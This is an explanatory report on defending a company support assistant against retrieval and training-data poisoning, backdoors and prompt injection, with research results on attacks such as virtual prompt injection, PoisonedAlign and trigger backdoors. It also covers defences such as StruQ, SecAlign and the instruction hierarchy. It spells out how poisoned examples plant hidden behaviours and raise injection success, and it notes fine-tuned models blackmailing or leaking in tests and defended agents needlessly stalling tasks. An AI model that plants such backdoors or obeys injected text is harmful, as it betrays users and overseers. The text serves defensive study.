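The most effective defence tested in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) was a hash list, which blocked every chunk from unapproved documents. The attacks that still worked used the descriptions of people, things and relationships that the system had written when indexing each document, which the hash list did not check. The company would face the same problem if it filtered out a ticket but kept the assistant's summary of it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*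 (2026) recommends keeping a record of origin attached through every step, including summarising.

A hash list can't distinguish a malicious new document from a genuine one that nobody has approved yet. If the company updates its returns policy, the assistant can't use the new version until someone adds its hash to the list. The check also depends on the approver's judgment, because a matching hash shows only that the text hasn't changed since approval. *TrustRAG* (2026) describes a system that records document fingerprints on a blockchain. The system is meant to make tampering detectable, and the paper states that it does not defend against prompt injection.

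An access filter applies the kind of per-user limits that the French and German agencies recommend. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three ways to build one:

- The database can store permissions with each chunk and apply them during the search. This is widely available, but a change of policy may mean updating every chunk.
- The company can keep separate collections for different groups of readers. This isolates documents best, at the cost of more storage and complexity.
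- The software can search everything and remove forbidden results before the model sees them. This is the easiest to build and the weakest, because one faulty filter exposes the document.

Fixed rules control access to documents better than a model's judgement does. According to *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of RAG defences, rules enforced inside the database completely stop one customer's search from returning another's documents. *ARBITER* (2025), which uses a language model to judge whether a user's role permits access, was right 85% of the time. According to the survey, a simple fixed filter scored higher on a measure that combines wrongly allowed and wrongly blocked requests.

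Access filters can also limit how far an injection spreads. If each customer's search covers only the reviewed pages and that customer's own tickets, a planted ticket can't affect other customers. It could affect only its author's own session, where the author could have typed the same text anyway. Staff who search all the tickets are still exposed.

| Harm | Provenance check | Access filter |
|---|---|---|
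| An outsider secretly alters an approved page | Prevents it | No effect |
| An approved author plants an instruction | Doesn't prevent it, but may identify the author | No effect |
| A customer asks for an internal page | No effect | Prevents it |
| One customer's ticket changes another's answers | Prevents it only by excluding tickets | Prevents it |
| A ticket makes the assistant misuse an internal page in a staff session | Prevents it only by excluding tickets | Doesn't prevent it, because staff may read both |

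To handle the last case, the company could have the assistant read tickets in one session and internal pages in another. An instruction planted in a ticket then couldn't make the assistant reveal an internal page. But the assistant could no longer use an internal repair guide to answer a customer's ticket, which may be why the company wanted retrieval.

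## How can training data steer a model later?

A planted training example changes the model's weights, so it can affect later answers even when the attacker's text isn't in the input, whereas a planted document affects an answer only while it is in the context window.

Suppose an attacker wants the company assistant to talk customers out of buying a particular kettle. One way is to write a document P and wait for the search to find it. The model, with weights θ, then draws its answer y to a customer's question x from

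p_θ(y | x, P)

The other way is to plant training examples that pair ordinary questions about the kettle with discouraging replies. Fine-tuning makes those replies more probable by moving the weights from θ to θ′, and the model answers later customers from

p_θ′(y | x)

The second formula does not include P. A log of the conversation would show an ordinary question and a slanted answer, and a filter that scans the input for planted instructions would find none.

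An attacker can also tie the planted behaviour to a trigger, such as a topic, a name or an odd phrase. Researchers call this a backdoor. The model behaves normally without the trigger, so tests that don't include it won't reveal the backdoor.

| | Planted in the corpus | Planted in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | The words appear in the model's input, where software can log and scan them | Nothing appears in the input; the only readable trace is in the training files, if the company kept them |
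| Duration | Acts whenever a search retrieves it, until someone deletes it | Acts whenever the trigger comes up, possibly for as long as the company uses the model |
| Removal | Delete the document and any notes or summaries made from it | Usually, retrain an earlier copy of the model without the bad examples |
| Who can plant it | Anyone who can write to the corpus | Anyone who writes, sells or publishes training examples, or whose ratings the developer trains on |

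Customers usually find it harder to get text into the training data than into the retrieval corpus. A ticket can enter the corpus within minutes, but the developer has to select a training example, and it has no effect until the next training run. Developers often train on public datasets, though, so an attacker may never have contacted the company.

### A prompt that nobody types

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, gave an early demonstration. The attacker chooses a set of questions X_t, such as all questions about Joe Biden, and a hidden instruction p, such as an instruction to be subtly negative. The aim is a model M that behaves as follows:

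- If x is in X_t, M(x) is the response to x with p added.
- Otherwise, M(x) is the normal response to x.

The instruction p is never in the input. To make the training examples, Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT write questions about the topic, added p to each one, and had another OpenAI model answer. They then deleted p and kept the questions with their slanted answers, so a model trained on these examples has to learn the instruction from the pattern in the answers.

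They replaced 520 of the 52,000 training examples for Alpaca 7B, a small open model, with examples of this kind. The table gives the share of negative answers to new questions on each topic.

| Topic | Clean model | Clean model with p in its input | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% | 11% | 44.5% |
| OpenAI | 6% | 21% | 72% |
| Abortion | 10% | 25.5% | 32% |

Training the instruction into Alpaca worked better than writing it in the input on all three topics, probably because Alpaca was poor at following instructions. With the instruction in its input, the stronger model that wrote the training answers gave about as many negative answers as the poisoned Alpaca. As few as 52 poisoned examples about Biden, 0.1% of the data, still raised the share of negative answers to 40%. The quality of answers to general questions hardly changed.

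Yan and colleagues also planted an instruction to insert a particular line of code in Python programs. The line appeared in 39.6% of the poisoned model's Python answers and 3% of its Java answers.

They tried two defences. The first had ChatGPT rate every training example and discarded the poor ones. This removed most of the poison in most settings, because an answer written for a hidden instruction tends to fit the visible question badly. The second added a request for accurate, unbiased answers to the model's input, and it did almost nothing to reduce the slanted opinions. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, a larger model, the same request cut negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%, but a clean model gave negative answers only 0.5% of the time. Adding a line to the system prompt is therefore unlikely to repair a poisoned model.

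### Making a model easier to inject

OWASP lists poisoning and prompt injection as separate risks, but an attacker can poison training data to make later prompt injections more effective. *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called PoisonedAlign, which targets alignment, the training that teaches a model which responses people prefer.

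The attacker starts with two unrelated prompts and their proper responses, (p₁, r₁) and (p₂, r₂). The attacker joins the prompts with z, a piece of wording typical of injection attacks, and labels the answer to the second prompt as the better one:

- Prompt: p₁ + z + p₂
- Preferred response: r₂
- Rejected response: r₁

Defensive fine-tuning methods such as SecAlign train a model to prefer responses that follow the user's instruction over responses that follow an injected one. The same training method can make a model less resistant to injection if the examples reward the opposite preference.

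Shao and colleagues took 1,000 examples from a public dataset of human preferences, added 100 poisoned ones, and trained four open models on the result. They tested injections on 49 combinations of an original and an injected task, with tasks such as detecting spam or correcting grammar. Their stricter score runs from 0 to 1 and gives full credit only if the model does the injected task correctly and abandons the original.

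| Model | Score after clean training | Score after poisoned training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.40 | 0.51 |

An attacker does not need a fixed phrase to trigger this weakness. The poisoned examples used one style of injection, but Llama 3 8B also became more vulnerable to four others. Its scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, so a developer who checked only those would not notice the weakness. Poisoning also worked with supervised fine-tuning, where it raised the attack score for GPT-4o mini from 0.40 to 0.60.

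A detector that looks for triggers in a model's input caught nearly every attack on the preference-trained Llama model when the attack used the same wording as the poisoned training data. On the version with supervised fine-tuning, it caught none of the attacks that had no special wording.

The clean models were already fairly easy to inject, so the poisoned examples worsened an existing weakness. One poisoned example for every ten clean ones is also a high proportion. Someone who publishes a dataset can choose that proportion, but a single customer of a large shop can't.

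### How many examples an attacker needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether a large dataset would cancel the effect of a few bad examples. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. Each contained a short piece of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. An attack counted as successful if the trigger later made the model write gibberish.

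The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made little difference. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

A backdoor that produces gibberish could make an assistant useless whenever the trigger appears, but it wouldn't get an attacker a refund or another customer's address. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code or bypassing safety rules. Earlier researchers found such behaviour harder to plant. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether these backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from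 English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to the company's situation. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests but planted examples of it complying when a trigger followed the request. For a given number of poisoned examples, the attack worked about as well with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern when they fine-tuned it through OpenAI's public service.

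The company should therefore worry about the number of bad conversations in its data, even if they are a tiny percentage. But it shouldn't treat 250 as a threshold, since that number comes from planting one simple behaviour during a model's original training. Anthropic also argues that attackers' main difficulty is getting their text into the training data, and that defenders have some advantage because they can inspect the data after the attacker has committed to it.

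### Clean data can strengthen the poison

Inspecting one batch of data at a time may not be enough to catch a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned examples with no visible effect can create a backdoor once a developer adds clean examples.

In their main experiment, Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German, then had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

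Their explanation is that the poisoned lists always combine the number task with the name. The model has no way to tell which of them goes with German, and training finds it easier to link German to the task. That link has no effect in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for lists of numbers. The clean lists show the same task without any connection to German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. In their simplified statistical model, the share of the trait that comes through when a prompt includes the trigger is

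L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With these values, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76%, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 3%.

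The formula is only a hypothesis, and it doesn't explain why very large numbers of poisoned examples sometimes work without clean data. But the effect also appeared with more worrying behaviour. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples of cheating on a task's grading, paired with a system prompt that asked for the cheating. When the model was trained only on those examples and given that prompt, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people's interests. When four-fifths of the training examples were clean, the figure was 15.7%. Under a normal system prompt, it stayed below 5%.

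Clean data doesn't always help the attacker. It made little difference in experiments by Souly and colleagues, and Clarke and colleagues cite others in which it weakened the poison. Their own language experiments used two small models and data they built for the purpose. It is too early to say how often this would happen by accident or how easily an attacker could arrange it.

Even if the company buys 5,000 support conversations from another shop, trains a trial model on them and finds nothing wrong, mixing them with its own conversations could still create a backdoor. It therefore needs to test the model trained on the final mixture. Filtering the data first doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that filtering barely reduced a fine-tuned model's tendency to leak information or resort to blackmail in test scenarios.

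### Harmless data can weaken safeguards

Fine-tuning can also do damage when nobody has planted anything. Unless the examples include refusals, nothing in the training loss rewards the model for keeping its earlier safety training. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues raised the concern in a 2023 paper titled *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*

Later work supports the concern, though the effect varies between datasets. *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025) describes models that kept their general abilities but became easier to jailbreak after fine-tuning on specialist material such as legal or cybersecurity texts. The choice of dataset mattered more than the method of attack. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that training models to act as agents could make them carry out harmful tasks they should have refused, even when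 the training data looked benign. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on harmless examples of tool use raised its rate of misbehaviour in the test scenarios to 15.5%.

None of these results measures prompt injection, and a model can become worse at refusing harmful requests without becoming easier to inject.

In *CyberLLMInstruct*, ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) measured seven open models' resistance to prompt injection before and after fine-tuning them on 54,928 cybersecurity examples. They rated security from 0 (completely vulnerable) to 1 (fully secure), and every model became less resistant. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.95 to 0.15, while its accuracy on an 80-question cybersecurity test rose from 81% to 92.5%. Phi 3 Mini held up best, falling from 0.88 to 0.40.

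This is alarming, but ElZemity and colleagues deliberately included malicious material such as phishing messages and attack code in the training data, and went through the data ten times, so the test doesn't show the effect of harmless data. Scores also fell in all ten of OWASP's 2025 categories, including weaknesses in embeddings, which mostly concern the retrieval database rather than the model. So the test may have measured a general tendency to comply with bad requests more than a specific weakness to injection.

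Task fine-tuning can also reduce prompt-injection risk. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) tested Jatmo, a method that takes a base model, which has not yet learned to follow instructions, and trains it for a single task. The experiments used a program that kept modifying its attacks against three small models trained only to summarise text. The attacks succeeded much less often than against models trained to follow instructions, but some still worked. This supports Schulhoff's case for fine-tuning a narrow tool, but the company assistant is not a narrow tool.

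Shao and colleagues also fine-tuned the same Llama 3 8B model on two unpoisoned datasets, using two training methods. Its injection score afterwards ranged from 0.37 to 0.54. The choice of clean data and training method therefore seems to affect the score, though these results don't show whether either made the model worse than it was before fine-tuning.

There is therefore little direct evidence on ordinary task fine-tuning. None of these studies took a chat model, fine-tuned it on harmless examples of a job like customer support, and reported how often it obeyed instructions in retrieved documents before and after. Some loss of resistance is reasonable to expect, given how often safety behaviour weakens, but the size of the loss is a guess. The drop from 0.95 to 0.15 would be a poor basis for predicting the effect of harmless customer-support examples.

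### Training on customers' conversations

Customers wrote the prompts in the company's fine-tuning data but not the replies. The training loss covers only the replies, so a customer couldn't directly choose what the assistant learned to say. In the poisoning experiments above, the attacker controlled both the prompts and the replies.

A determined customer with many accounts could influence the replies indirectly by including the same odd phrase in dozens of genuine complaints about broken kettles. The agents would grant the refunds, and the model might learn to associate the phrase with a refund. Ordinary complaints that agents turned down would provide the contrast that Clarke and colleagues describe. But producing that many genuine complaints would be slow and difficult, so this is probably not a serious threat to the old transcripts.

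The risk would be greater if the company retrained the assistant on its own chats. Customers in those chats would know that a model was reading their messages, and the model might have obeyed a planted instruction. Like a PoisonedAlign example, a chat in which it did so would contain a legitimate request, an injected request, and a reply to the injected one. Training on such chats would teach the assistant to obey similar instructions, even if the customers never intended to poison the training data.

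Customer ratings would make deliberate poisoning even easier. Shao and colleagues describe a user who types an injection and rates the reply as good if the model obeys and bad if it doesn't. Quality filtering like that used by Yan and colleagues might miss these chats, because the reply fits the request the attacker planted.

The company could take several precautions, none of which requires new technology:

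- It could train only on replies that staff have written or checked, and keep customers' ratings out of the training data.
- It could limit how many conversations any one account contributes, since a small number of bad examples may be enough.
- It could remove templates and tags that reveal which shop or system a conversation came from, so that they can't become triggers. Clarke and colleagues suggest this but haven't tested it.
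- It could keep its training files and a copy of the model from before fine-tuning, so that it can remove bad examples and retrain.
- It could run the same injection tests on the assistant before and after fine-tuning, with retrieval switched on.

If the fine-tuned model follows the instructions in noticeably more planted tickets than the original model does, the company could go back to the original and describe its tone and products in the system prompt instead.

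## How are models trained to ignore injected instructions?

Defensive fine-tuning methods differ mainly in how researchers build the training examples and what the training loss rewards. One early method avoided training on attacks by starting from a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions.

### One model for one task

An ordinary application adds some data D to the developer's prompt P and sends both to a general model M, so the reply is M(P + D). Piet, Alrashed and colleagues (2023), in *Jatmo*, replaced this with F(D), where F is a model that can do only the task described in P. They made F in three steps:

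1. They collected inputs for the task, such as sets of product reviews to summarise.
2. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo do the task on each input. GPT-3.5 Turbo is easy to inject, but these inputs contained no attacks.
3. They fine-tuned a base model on the pairs of inputs and outputs.

The Jatmo paper trained OpenAI's davinci-002 for seven tasks, with at most 400 examples each. The resulting models' output quality was within 2% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. The paper then tested planted instructions to output only the word "HACKED". The best attacks succeeded 87% of the time on average against GPT-3.5 Turbo and less than 0.5% of the time against the Jatmo models. An attack counted as a success only if the model wrote nothing else, but this strict rule made little difference. A reading of the 3,900 outputs for one task found only four partial successes.

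Jatmo needs a new model for every prompt, so it doesn't suit a chat assistant, where people ask for something different each time. Piet and colleagues also predicted that fine-tuning a model that already follows instructions would not prevent injection, because the model could still do many other tasks. They didn't test this, but *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* came close. It compared the Jatmo models with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an instruction-following model, fine-tuned on the same summarising data, and found GPT-3.5 Turbo much easier to attack.

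This supports OWASP's claim that task fine-tuning is not enough fairly directly, but it doesn't show whether the fine-tuning made GPT-3.5 Turbo harder to inject than before. The company's assistant is in the same position as that model, since it is also a chat model with added task training.

### Separate channels for instructions and data

Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) designed *StruQ* to let a single model do any task and still resist injection. It combines a program that prepares the input with a model trained to read that input.

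The program puts the developer's instruction and the untrusted data in separate sections, marked by reserved tokens. It deletes any text in the data that would turn into one of these tokens, and repeats this until none remain, because deleting one token can join the pieces of another. This stops an attacker from using the reserved tokens in a "completion attack", in which the data contains a fake reply followed by what looks like the developer's next instruction. Such attacks succeeded 96% of the time against an undefended Llama 7B.

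The model still has to learn what the sections mean. Chen, Piet and colleagues took a public set of instructions, data and replies, and changed some of the examples:

- Half stayed as they were, to keep the model useful.
- In a quarter, they added an instruction from another example to the end of the data.
- In the remaining quarter, they added a fake reply and then an instruction from another example, set off with made-up markers.

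Examples without a data section also stayed unchanged. The model was always trained to produce the reply to the original instruction, using the usual supervised fine-tuning loss.

The legitimate and injected instructions came from the same dataset, so the model couldn't tell them apart by style and had to use their position. This may explain why StruQ did better than BIPIA, a similar defence from about the same time that trained on specially written attacks and no clean examples. In Chen, Piet and colleagues' tests, an attack that told the model to ignore its earlier instructions still worked 54% of the time against BIPIA's model, whose ordinary answers also became much worse.

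StruQ cut the success rate of every handwritten attack to 2% or less. It did less well against attacks that a computer had optimised for each input:

| Attack | Llama 7B, undefended | Llama 7B with StruQ | Mistral 7B, undefended | Mistral 7B with StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model repeatedly rewrites the injection | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| A search uses the target's weights to find effective tokens (GCG) | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

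Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) tries about 256,000 variations per input and needs access to the model's internal calculations. An attacker with only a customer support form couldn't run it on the company's assistant, but could run it on a downloaded copy if the company used an open model.

The rewritten attacks are a more realistic concern. In 68% of them, the planted request was closely related to the legitimate task, while StruQ's training examples used unrelated requests chosen at random. A planted request about a kettle, in a ticket about a kettle, may therefore be harder for the model to ignore than the requests in its training examples.

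StruQ barely changed the quality of ordinary answers. GPT-4 rated the Llama model's answers above a reference model's 67.2% of the time without StruQ and 67.6% with it. For Mistral, this rate fell from 80.0% to 78.7%.

### Training on a good reply and a bad one

StruQ's training raises the probability of the correct reply but never shows the model the reply that an attacker wants. *SecAlign* identifies this as the main weakness. A model with a vocabulary of V tokens has V^L possible replies of L tokens, so making one more likely doesn't necessarily make a particular bad one much less likely.

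SecAlign therefore trains on preference pairs. Software builds each pair from two ordinary examples, by adding the instruction from one to the data of the other. For the company's assistant, a pair might look like this:

- **Instruction:** answer the customer's question, using the ticket.
- **Data:** a ticket about a leaking kettle, followed by a request for a short poem about autumn, which the software has borrowed from another example.
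- **Desired reply, y_w:** advice about the kettle.
- **Undesired reply, y_l:** the poem.

The instruction and the data together form the input x. Both replies already exist in the original dataset, so nobody has to write attacks or rate answers. The poem is harmless and was the correct reply in its own example; it is wrong here only because the request for it came from the ticket. SecAlign inserts the borrowed instruction directly in about 90% of the examples and uses a completion attack in the other 10%.

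The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises this loss:

L(θ) = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training, with weights θ, gives reply y to input x.
- π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model from before this training.
- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.
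- β controls how much a given change in probability counts. SecAlign uses 0.1.

Before training, the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose training makes the kettle advice twice as likely as before and the poem a thousand times less likely. The expression inside σ becomes 0.1 × (log 2 + log 1000), or about 0.76, and the loss falls to 0.38. If only the poem's probability had changed, the loss would still have fallen to 0.41. Most of the drop in loss in this example therefore comes from making the bad reply less likely, which StruQ's loss doesn't do directly.

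The SecAlign paper reports that on Llama 7B, the average log probability of the undesired reply fell to about −140 with StruQ and −300 with SecAlign. The next table gives the success rate of the strongest attack of each kind. The static attacks were the same for every model. The researchers ran the optimised attacks adaptively against each model after its defensive training, with full access to its weights.

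| Model | Defence | Static attacks | Optimised attacks | Win rate on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | None | 59% | 89% | 67.0% |
| | StruQ | 2% | 27% | 70.7% |
| | SecAlign | 0% | 1% | 69.2% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | None | 51% | 97% | 85.4% |
| | StruQ | 0% | 45% | 80.8% |
| | SecAlign | 0% | 8% | 85.9% |
| Llama 7B | None | 75% | 97% | 55.5% |
| | StruQ | 0.5% | 60% | 54.6% |
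| | SecAlign | 0% | 14% | 56.1% |

These results were impressive for their time, but the test was narrow. Every attack was an instruction to print one word, placed at the end of the data, where injections also appeared in the training examples. On a broader test with 9,100 different planted tasks, attacks at the end of the data succeeded 6.5% of the time against SecAlign's Llama 3 8B Instruct, and attacks at the start succeeded 11.0% of the time. Against the undefended model, the rates were 64.0% and 54.7%, respectively.

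Attacks on StruQ succeeded even less often on that test, about 2% of the time or less. But its model often failed to answer the legitimate question too. A judge preferred its answers to the undefended model's only 18.9% of the time, compared with 46.6% for SecAlign; 50% would mean no difference.

SecAlign does not establish what happens if a developer fine-tunes a defended model again. The company would be doing this if it trained a SecAlign model on support conversations.

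### Why SecAlign failed with agents

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) applied SecAlign to a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and tested it on agent tasks as well as single questions. On AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks for agents with tools, the share of tasks the model completed with no attack present fell from 59.8% to 6.2%.

Researchers traced much of the problem to the position of the injections. SecAlign's training examples always put the planted instruction last, so the model could do well by ignoring the last instruction, whoever wrote it. In AgentDojo, the user's request comes after instructions in the system message, so a model trained this way can ignore the request itself. When a user asked one of these models to read a file and adjust a rent payment, it returned an empty reply.

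Meta-SecAlign makes two changes to the training examples:

- It puts 45% of the injections at the start of the data and 45% at the end. The other 10% are completion attacks, which have to come at the end.
- The model's own replies, from before the training, replace those in the old dataset. For the desired reply, it answers the clean version of the example. For the undesired reply, it answers the injected instruction alone.

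Training the model on its own replies worked better than training it on replies from GPT-5, a stronger model. With GPT-5's replies, the model completed 57.7% of the AgentDojo tasks and attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time. With its own replies, it completed 84.5% of the tasks and attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues think that training on replies in another model's style mainly teaches the model to imitate that style.

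| Llama 3.3 70B | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| Web-browsing tasks completed, no attack | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| Attack success on AgentDojo | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Attack success on InjecAgent, another test of tool use | 53.8% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Attack success with GCG | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

SecAlign's 0% on AgentDojo is weak evidence of security, because the model hardly does anything at all. Meta-SecAlign's rise from 59.8% to 84.5% also calls for some caution, because the undefended Llama model often failed to call tools properly and the training happened to fix this. Scores for three of the other models fell by one to two points instead. Software that repeated the user's request after the untrusted text also helped all three versions in the table on AgentDojo and InjecAgent.

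None of the training examples involved agents, so the low attack success rates on AgentDojo and InjecAgent suggest that the model learned something fairly general. But GCG still succeeded almost half the time, and Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues write that prompt injection is not solved. GCG succeeded 28.8% of the time against SecAlign on Llama 3.1 8B, although the original SecAlign paper reported 0% on the slightly older Llama 3 8B Instruct. The models and set-ups differ, but the gap suggests that a published success rate may not carry over to a similar model.

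The method takes little compute by the standards of AI training. Training the 70B model took seven hours on eight high-end chips, and training an 8B model took less than half an hour. Meta has released both defended models for commercial use, so a company that can run an open model could use one without doing the defensive training itself.

### Ranking the sources of instructions

StruQ and SecAlign divide text into instructions and data. OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) proposed more levels. It compares a language model without privilege levels to an operating system that runs every program with full control of the machine. In the proposed hierarchy, the developer's system message ranks above the user's message, which ranks above tool results such as retrieved documents. If instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one.

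This ranking also covers direct injection. If a customer tells the assistant to reveal an internal page, the developer's privacy rule outranks the customer's request. Meta-SecAlign leaves this case out because it assumes that the user is honest.

OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on artificial conflicts between the levels, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning from human feedback. It later used the hierarchy in GPT-4o mini. In *SecAlign*'s tests, a simple static attack on that model succeeded 1% of the time. The researchers couldn't run GCG on it because that attack needs the model's weights, which OpenAI doesn't release. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the model would fare against a determined attacker.

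Later work has added detail to the ranking. Instructional segment embedding (2025) changes the model's architecture so that the priority of each piece of text is part of its input. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels and changes the DPO loss so that more serious violations count for more. For example, a tool result that overrides the platform's safety rules counts for more than a conflict between two low levels. SecAlign and the original DPO treat every bad reply as equally bad. Weighting violations by severity seems sensible, since a leaked address matters far more to the company than a reply in the wrong format.

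Google used stronger attacks in training. In its 2025 work on defending Gemini, an automated system wrote injections for realistic tasks involving tools and private data, tested them on Gemini, and refined the more promising ones. Google then fine-tuned Gemini on scenarios containing effective injections, with target replies that ignored the injected instruction and did what the user had asked.

SecAlign also considered training on optimised attacks, but estimated that GCG would take thousands of hours of computing time even for its small dataset. Attacks written by a language model take less computing time and can fit the user's task, which is where StruQ was weak. But the model is then trained only against the kinds of attack that the system can find. OpenAI's GPT-Red (2026) also automates the search for attacks, using self-play.

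### A tendency, not a rule

StruQ's front end deletes reserved markers from every ticket, but training only makes the model less likely to follow an instruction in the data section. Even after SecAlign training, the model could write the poem about autumn, and the probability could be much higher on an unusual ticket than on the training examples.

Meta-SecAlign shows quite literally that the defence is a matter of degree. It stores what the model has learned as a small set of extra weights, and uses them in the form

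W = W₀ + (α / r) · BA

where W₀ is a block of the original weights, B and A are the small matrices that training produced, and r is their size. The number α sets how strongly the extra weights count. A developer can change it after training, without any further training. At 0, the original model returns, and as α rises to the value used in training, attacks succeed less and less often. An access rule in a database has no such dial.

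Models also learn some of this tendency without defensive training. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that in the conversations used to train chat models, the replies nearly always follow the system message. A model therefore learns to trust some roles more than others. Correct labels matter because the model gives more weight to any text with a privileged label.

Many retrieval applications paste the retrieved chunks into the same message as the customer's question, so a model trained on the instruction hierarchy would treat a stranger's ticket as though the customer had typed it. The company should put retrieved text in the tool role, or in whichever role its model is trained not to take instructions from. Otherwise, it may get little benefit from that training.

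The training examples also don't fully determine what the model learns. The rules "ignore instructions in the data" and "ignore the last instruction" both fit SecAlign's examples perfectly, and the difference between them showed up only when somebody tested an agent. Randomising the injected instruction's position stopped the second rule from working as a shortcut, but there could be other shortcuts that no test has exposed yet.

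### When the user wants the model to follow a document

People often want a model to do something with the instructions in a text they give it. The easier case is when the model should treat the instructions as text, for example by translating a recipe or making a memo clearer. Defensive fine-tuning seems to help with this. When researchers asked for a clearer version of a sentence that was itself a command, the undefended Llama 3.3 70B rewrote it correctly 19.8% of the time, compared with 78.9% for Meta-SecAlign's version.

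This training is harder when the user wants the model to follow instructions in the text it reads. For example, an employee might ask the assistant to reset a password, and the reset page might contain an instruction to enter a code the system has just emailed. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks like this in *RAISED*. An undefended model fetched the code and finished the job. A model with defensive training stopped and asked the user for the code, even though it could have looked it up and had been told to complete the task without help.

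Dhouib and colleagues found this behaviour both with supervised training and with Meta-SecAlign's recipe, which they call SecAlign++. They blame the training examples, which include thousands of cases where following an instruction from the data is wrong and very few where it is right. The model therefore learns to read tool results for information but not to act on their guidance.

RAISED adds the missing cases. The model writes its own small tasks, many of which can be completed only by following legitimate guidance from a tool, and then solves them. It also writes injections for the tool results. A copy of the model then trains on each task with and without the injections, using the loss

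L(θ) = Σ_i KL( q_i ‖ p_θ(· | h_i′) )

Here q_i is the original model's probabilities for the next token at step i when there is no injection. The history h_i′ is the text so far, either clean or with an injection, and p_θ is the trained copy's probabilities given that history. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and is 0 when they match. Training aims to make the model do whatever it would have done if the attacker had written nothing. The model can still follow the reset page's guidance about the code, because that guidance is in both the clean text and the text with the injection.

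Dhouib and colleagues compared the methods on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer test in which outside text may contain legitimate instructions as well as attacks. These are the results for Gemma 4 12B, an open Google model:

| | Undefended | SecAlign++ | RAISED |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | 84.5% | 77.3% | 83.5% |
| Attack success on AgentDojo | 39.5% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
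| AgentDyn tasks completed, no attack | 61.7% | 45.6% | 60.0% |
| Attack success on AgentDyn | 53.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |

SecAlign++ reduces usefulness most on AgentDyn, as their explanation predicts. On five other tests of tool use, it did about as well as the undefended Gemma or better, so the training doesn't seem to make agents worse in general. A company whose assistant only answers questions from documents might never notice the loss.

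All the attacks in these tests were static. The model writes RAISED's training injections without seeing the user's request, so they may stand out from the task more than a careful attacker's text would.

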